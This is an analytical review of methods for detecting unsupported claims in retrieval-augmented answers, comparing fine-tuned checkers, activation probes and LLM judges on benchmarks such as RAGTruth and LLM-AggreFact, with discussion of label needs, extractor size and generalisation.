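1. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, read 35,554 labelled pairs of documents and claims and wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each.
2. Software discarded 14,258 samples because the verdict disagreed with the label. It dropped another 4,363 because the explanation did not make Llama-3.1-8B more confident in the correct label, and 5,004 because the sample did not help that model with at least half of ten varied test cases.
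3. Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate the remaining 11,929 samples.
4. Reinforcement learning on another 16,714 pairs gave the model one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led an untrained Llama-3.1-8B to the correct verdict.

The main measure for FaithLens is *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Across 12 test sets, the untrained model averaged 56.3 out of 100, the model without step 4 reached 82.6, and the finished checker reached 86.4. The reward for explanations contributed 0.7 points to the final score. In principle, an explanation that contained only the right verdict could also earn this reward, so the reward does not ensure that users get a useful reason.

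Writing out the reasoning does not always make a checker more accurate. Seo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter checker, ClearCheck, to answer either directly or after reasoning, and it scored 83.8 both ways. The gain from fine-tuning depends on the starting model. *HalluGuard* trained Qwen3-4B on 75,360 pairs of responses. In each pair, Qwen3-32B generated the response to imitate and Qwen3-0.6B generated the one to avoid. Training raised balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 73.8% to 75.7%, but on the RAGTruth part only from 83.7% to 84.0%. Qwen3-4B could already reason before giving a verdict, which may have left little room for improvement.

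### Which proprietary models have checkers beaten?

The table lists the main comparisons, scored out of 100. The RAGTruth rows come from *LettuceDetect*, the LLM-AggreFact rows from *HalluGuard*, and the rest from Si and colleagues. Their 12 datasets are the 11 in LLM-AggreFact plus HoVer, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Checker | Proprietary judge | Test set | Metric | Checker's score | Judge's score |
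|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large (396M) | GPT-4-turbo | RAGTruth | F1 | 79.2 | 63.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | GPT-4-turbo | RAGTruth | F1 | 78.7 | 63.4 |
| RAG-HAT (8B) | GPT-4-turbo | RAGTruth | F1 | 83.9 | 63.4 |
| MiniCheck-7B | GPT-4o | LLM-AggreFact | balanced accuracy | 77.4 | 75.9 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM-AggreFact | balanced accuracy | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| HalluGuard-4B | GPT-4o | LLM-AggreFact | balanced accuracy | 75.7 | 75.9 |
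| FaithLens-8B | o3 | 12 sets | macro-F1 | 86.4 | 82.1 |
| FaithLens-8B | GPT-4.1 | 12 sets | macro-F1 | 86.4 | 83.0 |
| FaithLens-8B | GPT-5.2 | 12 sets | macro-F1 | 86.4 | 86.1 |

*HalluGuard* also credits Lynx, which comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with outperforming GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet.

The largest margins are on RAGTruth, but they are the least informative because LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's training answers, which share their tasks, generators and annotation rules with the test answers. It could learn what RAGTruth's annotators count as unsupported, while GPT-4-turbo had to rely on its prompt. TinyLettuce's synthetic test has the same problem, because one process produced both its training and test data.

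GPT-4-turbo's score, which *LettuceDetect* takes from earlier work, also reflects the fact that it flagged far too many answers. It caught 97.9% of the hallucinated answers, but only 46.9% of its flags were right. Since 34.9% of the test answers contain hallucinations, it must have flagged about 73% of all answers. On data-to-text, its recall was 100% and its precision was 64.3%, the same as the share of answers with hallucinations, so it must have flagged practically every answer. Flagging every answer in the full test set would give an F1 of 51.7, not far below GPT-4-turbo's 63.4. A different prompt, or a graded score with a suitable threshold, might have closed much of the gap with the fine-tuned model.

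Newer judges do better than older ones, but LettuceDetect-large still looks competitive on its own benchmark. Its F1 was 70.2 on questions, 59.7 on summaries and 88.5 on data-to-text, compared with 60.0, 57.3 and 86.2 for GPT-5.4-mini in Parchiev and colleagues' tests. The two studies may have used different answers or chosen thresholds differently, so only the lead on questions is large enough to take seriously.

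The LLM-AggreFact results are more useful for predicting performance on new text, because MiniCheck-7B and HalluGuard were trained on other data. But the margins are small. MiniCheck-7B scored 1.5 points higher than GPT-4o and 0.2 higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while HalluGuard roughly matched GPT-4o, scoring 0.2 points lower.

FaithLens appears to have the strongest result, since it beat GPT-5.2, a full-size model from December 2025, by an average of 0.3 points across 12 test sets. But it scored higher on only four of them. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven, including RAGTruth (89.2 to 86.8), and they tied on HoVer. FaithLens had the higher average because it won by 6.3 points on one set of news summaries and by 7.4 on summaries of council meetings.

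Si and colleagues also tried splitting each claim into smaller facts, but this only raised GPT-4o from 76.1 to 76.6 and FaithLens from 86.4 to 86.6. Checking answers statement by statement helped GPT-4o much more in Belikova and colleagues' RAGAS test, probably because RAGAS started from whole answers, while most claims in these 12 sets are already single sentences.

### What solved examples do for a judge

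Seo and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would put large models ahead of fine-tuned checkers. They combined examples from 14 datasets, including every dataset in LLM-AggreFact, and corrected or removed many with doubtful labels, leaving 1,590. They then prompted 12 models, first with instructions alone and then with nine solved examples added. Both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. The table gives macro-F1 on the cleaned set.

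| Model | Without examples | With nine examples |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2 | 73.9 |
| ClearCheck-8B | 83.8 | – |
| MiniCheck-7B | 81.2 | – |

Adding examples improved all but one of the 12 models. The choice of examples mattered little, since GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine examples. But the instructions also changed. The prompt without examples allowed statements that the document strongly implied, while the one with examples required the document to support every piece of information. Some of the gain may come from this stricter rule.

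MiniCheck-7B trailed most on claims that need several steps of reasoning. On the LLM-AggreFact examples, it scored 86.7, compared with 90.9 for o1 with solved examples. The gap was wider on HoVer (76.8 against 87.9) and widest on CoverBench (60.0 against 78.5), which includes tables and other complex formats.

Seo and colleagues designed ClearCheck to narrow this gap. To make training data, they had a large model extract a fact from a Wikipedia article, ask a follow-up question about it, and answer that question from another article. The model repeated these steps to build chains of facts, then turned each chain into a statement that no single article could support. The researchers made unsupported versions by removing some of the articles or changing a detail. Trained on ANLI plus 25,200 of these examples, ClearCheck scored 83.9 on HoVer and 69.0 on CoverBench when answering directly. A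 fine-tuned checker can therefore learn to combine evidence, but it needs training examples that require combining it.

The cleaned labels may favour large judges. MiniCheck-7B ranked second among nine models before the cleaning and fifth afterwards. Seo and colleagues chose which labels to review by looking for disagreements with four large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they missed any mistakes that all four shared with the original labels. They therefore left those four out of the ranking, and the same caution applies to GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores in the table. The result for o1 is safer because it was not one of the four, but it comes from the same company as two of them.

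The same study casts doubt on some of FaithLens's comparisons. Si and colleagues write that they tested on the cleaned labels and copied the scores of models that Seo and colleagues had already tested. But the copied scores appear to be from before the cleaning. The table shows macro-F1 on the LLM-AggreFact examples, with no solved examples in the judges' prompts. The FaithLens column averages the scores from the 11 sets, while Seo and colleagues pooled the sets, which should cause small differences.

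| Model | Score in FaithLens | Seo and colleagues, original labels | Seo and colleagues, cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.3 | 76.8 | 85.0 |
| o1 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 85.4 |
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 79.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.8 | 82.7 | 88.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 81.2 | 81.6 | 86.7 |

If FaithLens was scored on cleaned labels, its large lead over these models is mostly an artefact. Seo and colleagues' cleaned scores, averaged over the same 12 sets, are 85.1 for MiniCheck-7B, 88.3 for GPT-4o and about 90 for o1, the last two with solved examples, compared with 86.4 for FaithLens. The comparisons with GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5.2 avoid this problem because Si and colleagues ran those models themselves. But if solved examples helped GPT-5.2 a quarter as much as they helped GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 would overtake FaithLens.

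### Checkers and probes on the same answers

The best Grounding Probe, on Qwen2.5 14B, had a higher AUROC than LettuceDetect-large on the RAGTruth test answers (0.894 against 0.864) but a lower F1 (0.763 against 0.792). Both trained on the same answers, but LettuceDetect learned from the marked words, while the probe had only one label per answer. The probe's extractor has about 35 times as many parameters as LettuceDetect-large, but the probe still led on AUROC with a 3-billion-parameter extractor (0.879).

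Breaking the AUROCs down by task shows where the probe's advantage comes from:

| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.855 | 0.746 | 0.897 |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.858 | 0.838 | 0.880 |

The probe and LettuceDetect were almost equal on question answering, and LettuceDetect was slightly better on data-to-text. Rathmayr and colleagues suggest that matching words is especially informative in data-to-text because the answer describes a structured record. The probe was far ahead on summaries, where an unsupported statement can closely resemble the source. It also did better on answers from GPT-4 (0.811 against 0.767) and GPT-3.5-turbo (0.824 against 0.731). These results come closest to checking a proprietary generator, but each is based on fewer than 50 hallucinated answers.

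Unlike the Grounding Probe, LettuceDetect also marks which parts of an answer are hallucinated. *LettuceDetect* reports that the larger version of the model had an F1 of 58.9 for matching the exact characters that annotators marked, compared with 28.3 for GPT-4-turbo.

Volodichev and colleagues compared their extractors with two ready-made checkers that score claims. The extractor in the table uses hidden states and sink scores. The table gives AUROC, then F1.

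| Detector | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.881 / 0.578 | 0.822 / 0.717 | 0.751 / 0.616 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.852 / 0.563 | 0.703 / 0.663 | 0.726 / 0.604 |
| Qwen3-4B as extractor | 0.875 / 0.566 | 0.877 / 0.776 | 0.820 / 0.674 |

MiniCheck-7B roughly tied with the extractor on RAGTruth questions but was clearly behind on the other two sets. Its RAGTruth result is impressive because the extractors had training answers from each benchmark, while MiniCheck-7B used benchmark labels only to set its F1 threshold. An organisation with no labelled answers could not train a probe, so it could expect more from a checker like this.

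### Why MiniCheck scored both 0.663 and 0.881

Rathmayr and colleagues also tested MiniCheck on RAGTruth, but their AUROC was only 0.663, far below the 0.881 in the table above. The two tests differed in three ways:

| | AUROC 0.663 | AUROC 0.881 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | MiniCheck-Flan-T5-L, 770 million parameters | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
| Input | source, question and answer | a premise and a claim, with long premises in chunks |
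| Test answers | 2,700 from all three tasks | questions only, with some low-quality answers removed |

The choice of test answers does not explain the gap. The smaller MiniCheck's AUROC was only 0.490 to 0.605 within single tasks, so testing it on questions alone would have lowered its score. Its pooled AUROC is probably higher because hallucinations are much more common in data-to-text answers, and mixing tasks with different base rates can make ranking easier, as mixing generators can.

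The remaining possible explanations are the model version and the input. The 7-billion-parameter model is about nine times larger and starts from a different base model, so it may be a much better checker. But scores near 0.5 suggest that the smaller model's input was in a form it could not use well. MiniCheck's models expect one claim at a time, and a whole RAGTruth answer usually contains many. Running both versions on the same answers, split into sentences, would show how much each factor matters. Until then, the 0.663 result is weak evidence against claim checkers in general.

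### Averaging the two scores

Checkers and probes make different mistakes, so combining them can work better than choosing one. Rathmayr and colleagues took a weighted average of LettuceDetect's score and the Grounding Probe's:

combined score = 0.45 × checker + 0.55 × probe

Four hypothetical answers show how this can correct errors in both.

| Answer | Correct label | Checker | Probe | Combined |
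|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hallucinated | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| B | hallucinated | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| C | supported | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| D | supported | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.420 |

The checker wrongly ranks C above B, and the probe wrongly ranks D above A. Each gets three of the four hallucinated–supported pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.75. The combined score gets all four right. If both detectors had made the same mistake, averaging could not have corrected it.

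On the RAGTruth test answers, combining LettuceDetect-large with the 14-billion-parameter probe raised the AUROC to 0.924, which is 0.060 higher than LettuceDetect-large alone and 0.030 higher than the probe alone. F1 rose to 0.820. The expected calibration error fell to 0.037, compared with 0.101 for LettuceDetect-large and 0.073 for the probe. With the 3-billion-parameter extractor, the combination still reached an AUROC of 0.915 and an F1 of 0.809.

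Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weight of 0.45 by looking at test results. With equal weights, the AUROC hardly changes (0.924), but F1 falls to 0.804. Mixing the tasks also inflates the scores. When the AUROC is computed separately for each of the three tasks and then averaged, it is 0.901 for the combination and 0.859 for the probe alone, so the gain over the probe is larger than when the tasks are mixed.

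A single well-trained checker can do as well or better by F1. The 8-billion-parameter RAG-HAT scored 0.839 on RAGTruth, and LettuceDetect-v2, a newer 2-billion-parameter model that writes out the unsupported spans, scored 0.818. The researchers left LettuceDetect-v2 out of their average because it does not produce the graded score that averaging requires.

### Sending only uncertain answers to the probe

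Averaging runs both detectors on every answer, while routing runs the checker first and uses the probe only when the checker is unsure. Rathmayr and colleagues accepted the checker's result when its score was below 0.09 or above 0.79, which settled about 54% of cases across a larger set that also included HaluEval. For the rest, the probe's score replaced the checker's. Compared with LettuceDetect-large alone, routing raised AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 but lowered F1 by 0.026 to 0.042, even at the best threshold.

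The researchers blame the mixture of two scales. Answers settled in the first stage keep scores near zero, while the probe spreads the others across the middle, and they argue that no single threshold works for both groups. This explanation seems incomplete, because any threshold between 0.09 and 0.79 would leave the first-stage verdicts unchanged, so it could be chosen to suit only the probe's answers.

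Two other features of the design could explain the loss. Routing discards the checker's score on the answers that are hardest to classify and uses only the probe, which had the lower F1 at a threshold of 0.5. The first stage also mixed LettuceDetect's score with word overlap and other simple text features, so its confident verdicts may have been less accurate than LettuceDetect's own. Averaging avoids both problems and also lets the probe's score correct the checker's confident mistakes, which routing never sends to the probe.

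## How large must the extractor be, and how many labels does it need?

On RAGTruth, extractors with about half a billion parameters have scored almost as well as ones more than ten times larger. On other test sets, extractors with about 4 billion parameters have clearly outperformed the smallest ones. The label requirement is often harder to meet. A few hundred labels are enough on some datasets but not on others, and even hundreds of thousands help little if they record the wrong thing.

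### Three size comparisons

The table gives the AUROC of the smallest and largest extractor in each comparison.

| Detector | Test set | Smallest extractor | Largest extractor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighteen-signal ensemble | RAGTruth | 0.825 (0.5B) | 0.837 (9B) | 0.012 |
| Grounding Probe | RAGTruth | 0.879 (3B) | 0.894 (14B) | 0.015 |
| Hidden states and sink scores | RAGTruth questions | 0.866 (0.6B) | 0.874 (8B) | 0.008 |
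| Hidden states and sink scores | HaluBench | 0.814 (0.6B) | 0.881 (8B) | 0.067 |
| Hidden states and sink scores | TRIVIA+ | 0.796 (0.6B) | 0.824 (8B) | 0.028 |

The ensemble in the first row comes from Singh and colleagues, who tested seven extractors. Scores ranged from 0.814 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.837 for Gemma-2-9B, so the largest gap between any two extractors, 0.023, was between two sizes of the same model. In the Llama family, the 3-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion one by 0.005, or by 0.003 in another of the paper's tables. Singh and colleagues treat this as a counter-example to "bigger is better", but they give no confidence intervals. Rathmayr and colleagues report 95% intervals of about ±0.013 for the Grounding Probe on 2,700 answers. Singh and colleagues tested on only about 2,260, so the smaller Llama's lead could easily be noise.

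The Grounding Probe's gain of 0.015 is also uncertain, because the intervals for the 3- and 14-billion-parameter extractors overlap. The gain depended on the task. Of the four extractors, the 14-billion-parameter model did best on summaries, where scores ranged from 0.770 to 0.838, but worst on questions, where they ranged only from 0.858 to 0.870. An organisation that mainly checks summaries therefore has more reason to try a large extractor.

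In the tests by Volodichev and colleagues, increasing the extractor's size beyond 4 billion parameters improved detection very little. Going from 0.6 to 4 billion raised the AUROC by 0.063 on HaluBench and 0.024 on TRIVIA+, while going from 4 to 8 billion added 0.004 on each. The classifier received 128 features per answer at every size, so the gains did not come simply from having more features.

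### What do the flat results on RAGTruth show?

Similar scores at every size could mean that small models represent support as well as large ones do, or that the detectors share something that matters more than the extractor.

All seven of Singh and colleagues' ensembles received essentially the same values for three of their eighteen signals, because those three do not use the extractor's activations. These signals are the score from the separate checker HHEM-2.1, the answer's relative length, and its word overlap with the source. HHEM's open version scored 0.852 by itself on RAGTruth questions in Volodichev and colleagues' tests, so this signal alone could bring an ensemble with a weak extractor close to one with a strong extractor. Singh and colleagues do not report results without the HHEM score.

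The shared signals cannot explain everything, though, because the same kind of ensemble showed a clearer size effect on other data. The next table shows how much the AUROC changed when Singh and colleagues replaced the smaller model in a family with the larger one, using the version of the ensemble trained on all five of their datasets.

| Models | RAGTruth | MedHallu | ANLI | MiniCheck's synthetic claims |
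|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | +0.008 | +0.016 | +0.052 | +0.054 |
| Gemma-2, 2B to 9B | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.033 | +0.037 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | −0.003 | +0.006 | +0.016 | +0.025 |

Singh and colleagues attribute the gain on MedHallu, which covers medical questions, to the larger models' biomedical knowledge. The gains are bigger on ANLI and the MiniCheck claims, where the detector must judge whether one text follows from another. Their conclusion that detection quality levels off regardless of size therefore fits RAGTruth much better than it fits their other data.

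Volodichev and colleagues' attention features suggest why RAGTruth is different. On its questions, seven attention features from the 0.6-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.852, almost the same as the 0.856 from the 8-billion-parameter model, so even a very small model's attention contains a useful signal there. On HaluBench, the same features scored only 0.627 and 0.660, so a good detector needs richer information there. Hidden states provided it, with an AUROC that rose with model size from 0.792 to 0.846.

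Singh and colleagues also conclude that model family matters more than size, but the best family differs between studies. Gemma-2-9B was their best extractor. When Belikova and colleagues compared it with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it came last with all four classifiers.

Size can matter much more on other tasks. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Probes on 1.5-billion-parameter models did no better than chance, while probes on models above 7 billion were right 70% to 80% of the time. Gains can also continue well beyond the sizes this report counts as small. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares two probes that look for invented details, such as names, in long answers. The probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama had an AUC of 0.933, against 0.910 for the one on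 an 8-billion-parameter Llama, even though the smaller model had written the answers.

A model of 3 to 4 billion parameters is a sensible starting point for checking answers against a source. Comparing it with a smaller or larger model requires another run over the same answers but no new labels. Training with a larger extractor needs more care, since the Grounding Probe got worse as the Qwen models grew when it was trained without a projection or a tuned penalty.

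### From 50 labels to 1,000

Belikova and colleagues measured how AUROC changed with the number of labelled answers. Their figures appear to be averages over all their recipes and extractors. The last two rows show GPT-4o for comparison.

| Labelled answers | EManual | ExpertQA | RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.525 | 0.694 | 0.660 |
| 100 | 0.557 | 0.729 | 0.657 |
| 250 | 0.590 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
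| 500 | 0.605 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| 750 | 0.606 | 0.796 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.643 | 0.799 | – |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4o inside RAGAS | 0.821 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

According to the abstract, 250 training samples are enough to perform comparably to strong proprietary baselines. With 250 labels, the average extractor beat the plain prompt on ExpertQA and RAGTruth but not on EManual, where it needed 1,000. It trailed RAGAS by 0.051 on ExpertQA, 0.102 on RAGTruth and 0.230 on EManual.

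On EManual, the best recipe in the paper's main comparison with GPT-4o scored 0.054 above the mean of all 16. If it kept that lead at 250 labels, it would score about 0.64 and narrowly beat the plain prompt. But the main comparison probably used more than 250 labels, since its 16 recipes average 0.643 on EManual, 0.783 on ExpertQA and 0.757 on RAGTruth, all higher than the 250-label averages. The evidence that 250 labels are enough is therefore weaker than the abstract suggests, and at least 1,000 would be a safer plan for a team with an unfamiliar kind of document.

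The total number of labels matters less than how many of the labeled answers are hallucinated. In RAGTruth's test set, 9.3% of GPT-4's answers contain unsupported material, so 250 random answers at that rate would include about 23 hallucinated ones. Setting aside a fifth of the labels for validation, as Belikova and colleagues did, would leave about 18 hallucinated answers for training and 5 for validation.

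When Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+, they collected more hallucinated answers for the same effort by keeping only questions for which one generator's answer shared few words with a reference answer. About 35% of the answers they labelled were hallucinated. A team without reference answers could select answers that a ready-made checker scores as doubtful. A probe trained on such a selection will tend to overestimate the probability of hallucination in ordinary traffic, so its threshold should come from a random sample of that traffic.

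*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found no signal with a similar number of labels. It tested 22 detection methods on 500 RAGTruth answers, using 400 for training, and every AUROC fell between 0.43 and 0.57. A shortage of labels does not easily explain this, since Belikova and colleagues reached 0.766 with 500. The cause may be a mismatch between answers and labels. *PARALLAX* describes the model under test as responding freely, but RAGTruth's labels belong to answers from six older generators. If the probes were given new answers paired with old labels, their scores should be near chance.

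Fine-tuning may need many more labels than probing, since it adjusts a whole model. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeBERTa, a small encoder, had an F1 of 0.01 when trained on 2,100 labels from HaluEval, 0.70 with 5,300, and 0.95 with all 21,000. HaluEval is an easy benchmark, so the near-zero score at 2,100 labels may be due more to the training procedure than to a lack of information in the labels. Still, a team with only a few hundred labels is safer with a probe, or with a ready-made checker that needs no labels.

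### Do more labels help if they are the wrong kind?

The Grounding Probe's 15,090 RAGTruth labels worked far better than a set of question-answering labels that was 28 times as large for the Qwen models and 7 times as large for Llama. The larger set had no source texts, so a probe trained on it could learn signs that an answer was wrong, but not how to compare an answer with a document. The two sets of probes also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

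Singh and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, with a smaller effect. They trained one ensemble on 10,563 RAGTruth answers and another on those answers plus roughly 40,000 samples from four other datasets, using the same extractors, signals and type of classifier. On RAGTruth, the ensemble with less data did better for all seven extractors, by 0.013 to 0.023. The extra samples included single claims and artificially altered answers, which may contain different clues from ordinary RAG answers. A team with enough labels from its own system should therefore test whether public data helps before adding it.

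### Labels from people and labels from judges

Human labels also contain errors. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The researchers attribute the errors to the long sources, and they combined several votes per sentence to compensate. A commercial model prompted as a judge matched the final labels 74.9% of the time, so one judge label was about as reliable as one label from a trained person.

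How much the errors matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a labeller gets a share *e* of answers wrong at random, whatever they contain. If an answer has probability *p* of being hallucinated, the probability that it receives the label "hallucinated" is

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

With *e* = 0.25, a *p* of 0.8 becomes 0.65 and a *p* of 0.2 becomes 0.35. The answers stay in the same order, so a probe can still learn to rank them correctly. But the difference between them is halved, so the probe needs about four times as many labels to estimate it equally well. On this calculation, 250 judge labels would be equivalent to about 60 perfect ones.

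Systematic errors are worse than random ones because adding more labels doesn't reduce their effect. If a judge regularly accepts plausible additions such as "Hey Chrysler", a probe trained on its verdicts will learn to accept them too. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) acknowledges this risk for its own probes and reports that its judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 TruthfulQA answers. That figure excludes 147 of the original 2,000 answers, on which the judge had changed its verdict from hallucinated to factual. Counting all 147 as errors would lower the agreement to about 88%. Also, TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true, not whether a source supports them.

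Comparing two judges is a weaker check. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, replacing test labels from Claude Sonnet 4 with labels from Claude Opus 4 changed the probes' AUC by only 0.008 to 0.013. But both judges come from Anthropic and may make some of the same mistakes.

In practice, training on a judge's labels instead of human labels can lower F1 only slightly. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on TRIVIA+ and reached an F1 of 0.663 with human labels and 0.643 with the judge's, a difference that could be noise. When they changed 15% of the human labels, either at random or by substituting the votes of dissenting annotators, F1 fell to between 0.631 and 0.638. The kind of error made little difference, contrary to what the calculation above would suggest, but they did not repeat the experiment with a probe.

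Judge labels are much riskier for testing than for training. On TRIVIA+, one judge used the labelling model's prompt with three solved examples added. Its F1 was 0.929 against the labelling model's verdicts but 0.692 against human labels. A team can therefore let a judge label most of its training answers, if the judge's terms of use allow it, but people should label the test answers.

### How much work is it to label 250 answers?

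None of these studies reports how long labelling took, so this estimate is rough. The median source for a RAGTruth question has 1,200 characters, or about 200 words, which takes about a minute to read. If checking each of five sentences takes half a minute, and recording the result takes some more time, each answer takes about four minutes. One person could then label 250 answers in about 17 hours.

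Answers with longer sources take much more time to label. The average source in TRIVIA+ has 9,300 characters, or about 1,550 words, which takes six or seven minutes to read. With a minute to find the evidence for each sentence, an answer takes about 12 minutes to label, and 250 answers take 50 hours. If two people label every answer, the totals rise to about 33 hours for the shorter sources and 100 hours for the longer ones, not counting the time to resolve disagreements. At four minutes each, labelling the Grounding Probe's 15,090 training answers once would take about 1,000 hours.

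These estimates leave out the answers needed for a final test. Rathmayr and colleagues' test set included 450 answers from GPT-4, of which 42 were hallucinated. Even with 42 hallucinated answers, the 95% interval for their combined detector's AUROC ran from 0.807 to 0.930. A team whose generator rarely hallucinates may therefore need to label more answers to test its probe than to train it.

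## Does a trained detector work on new text?

The text a detector is used on will differ from its training data in its mix of generators, tasks, documents and hallucination rates. So far, a new generator has barely reduced the Grounding Probe's performance. New tasks and new kinds of document have reduced detectors' performance much more, in some cases to chance. A new hallucination rate need not affect how well a detector ranks answers, but a threshold that worked well at the old rate may then produce mostly false alarms.

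### New generators

An extractor receives only text, so its probe can score answers from any generator, but the probe might have learned how particular generators write. To test this, Rathmayr and colleagues left each of RAGTruth's six generators out of the training data in turn, refitted their probes, and scored that generator's answers. With training sets of equal size, the average AUROC was 0.002 to 0.004 higher when the generator was left out than when it was included.

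That test was lenient because all six generators had answered the same prompts. A probe trained without GPT-4's answer to a prompt could still have been trained on the five other answers to it. When the researchers also removed the test prompts from training, AUROC fell by 0.003 on average, with an interval from a loss of 0.018 to a gain of 0.013. They conclude that an unseen generator lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02.

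Singh and colleagues also report similar scores for all six generators, but these scores do not measure how detection varies by generator. Their processed data did not record which model wrote each answer, so they used six artificial groups of 377 answers. Any detector should score about equally well on such groups.

RAGTruth's generators all date from 2023. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) is the closest test on newer ones, using Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. It trained each detector on one model's answers and then applied it to other models' answers, including those of models from another family. The detectors still worked, and their performance depended more on the size of the model behind the detector than on whether that model had written the answers. Detectors built on smaller models generally did worse on answers from stronger generators.

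That last result is a reason for caution about small extractors, but it may not apply to RAG. The answers were to trivia questions from TriviaQA, where a small model's limited knowledge matters more than it does in RAG. No test found so far measures how well a small extractor checks source-based answers from a proprietary model released in 2025 or 2026.

### New tasks

Rathmayr and colleagues also ran their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval without further training. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four extractors.

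| Task | RAGTruth test set | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summaries | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | – | 0.682–0.804 |

The researchers suggest that dialogue is hard because RAGTruth contains none. That cannot explain why the probes also lost 0.10 to 0.17 on summaries, which RAGTruth does contain.

Answer length may explain why scores stayed high only on question answering. Volodichev and colleagues found that length alone separates hallucinated from faithful answers to HaluEval questions with an AUROC of 0.970, which is better than any of the probes. Length is also somewhat predictive on RAGTruth questions (0.712), so a probe trained on them could learn to score long answers as hallucinated and do well on HaluEval as a result. On RAGTruth summaries, length is barely better than chance (0.515), so a probe trained on them could not have learned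 the same shortcut. The high question-answering scores are therefore weak evidence that the probes learned to recognise missing support.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, got worse results with probes on a generator's own hidden states. They trained logistic regressions and random forests on Llama-2-7B's hidden states from its RAGTruth answers, then tested them on its answers to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and got AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54. A logistic regression trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored 0.45 to 0.56.

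In the same comparison, however, the probes were weak even on the task they were trained on, where the logistic regression scored only 0.56 to 0.60. It used only the hidden state of the last token, and Rathmayr and colleagues found that single tokens work much worse than an average over the answer's tokens. The experiment shows that a weak probe does not become useful on a new task, but not how much a good probe's score would drop.

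Dubanowska and colleagues also found a reason a probe might fail on a new task. A logistic regression on the last token's state detected with perfect accuracy whether the prompt contained the structured data used in data-to-text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A probe trained on all three tasks can therefore lower its training error by identifying the task, which doesn't help it detect hallucinations in a fourth task.

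Results on factual questions are mixed. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) trained detectors on three of four datasets and tested them on the fourth, using Llama-3.1-8B. The lookback ratio reached a macro-F1 of 74 out of 100 on TriviaQA, 68 on HaluEval and 65 on NQ-Open, which contains real search queries, but only 60 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. A hidden-state classifier like Azaria and Mitchell's scored between 56 and 74. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for a model's uncertainty did well on familiar data and largely failed elsewhere. With Llama, no method scored above 0.35 on the data least like the training data, on a scale from 0 (a random ranking) to 1 (a perfect one). When an LLM judge supplied the labels, a classifier on a middle layer lost less performance on new data than one on the last layer, which favours the Grounding Probe's design.

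### Longer sources

Singh and colleagues trained their seven ensembles without any LLM-AggreFact data, then tested them on it. Balanced accuracy ranged from 67.1% to 69.9%, compared with 75.0% for the small fine-tuned version of MiniCheck. They attribute the gap to source length. They had cut sources to 1,200 characters during training, while LLM-AggreFact's sources average about 3,000.

Word overlap, one of the eighteen signals, shows how this could happen. It is the number of distinct words that the source and answer share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Suppose an answer has 10 distinct words, and all of them appear in the source. If the source has 100 distinct words, the overlap is 10/100, or 0.10. If it has 250, the overlap is 0.04. The source supports the answer equally well in both cases, but an ensemble trained on short sources may treat the lower value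 as a sign of hallucination.

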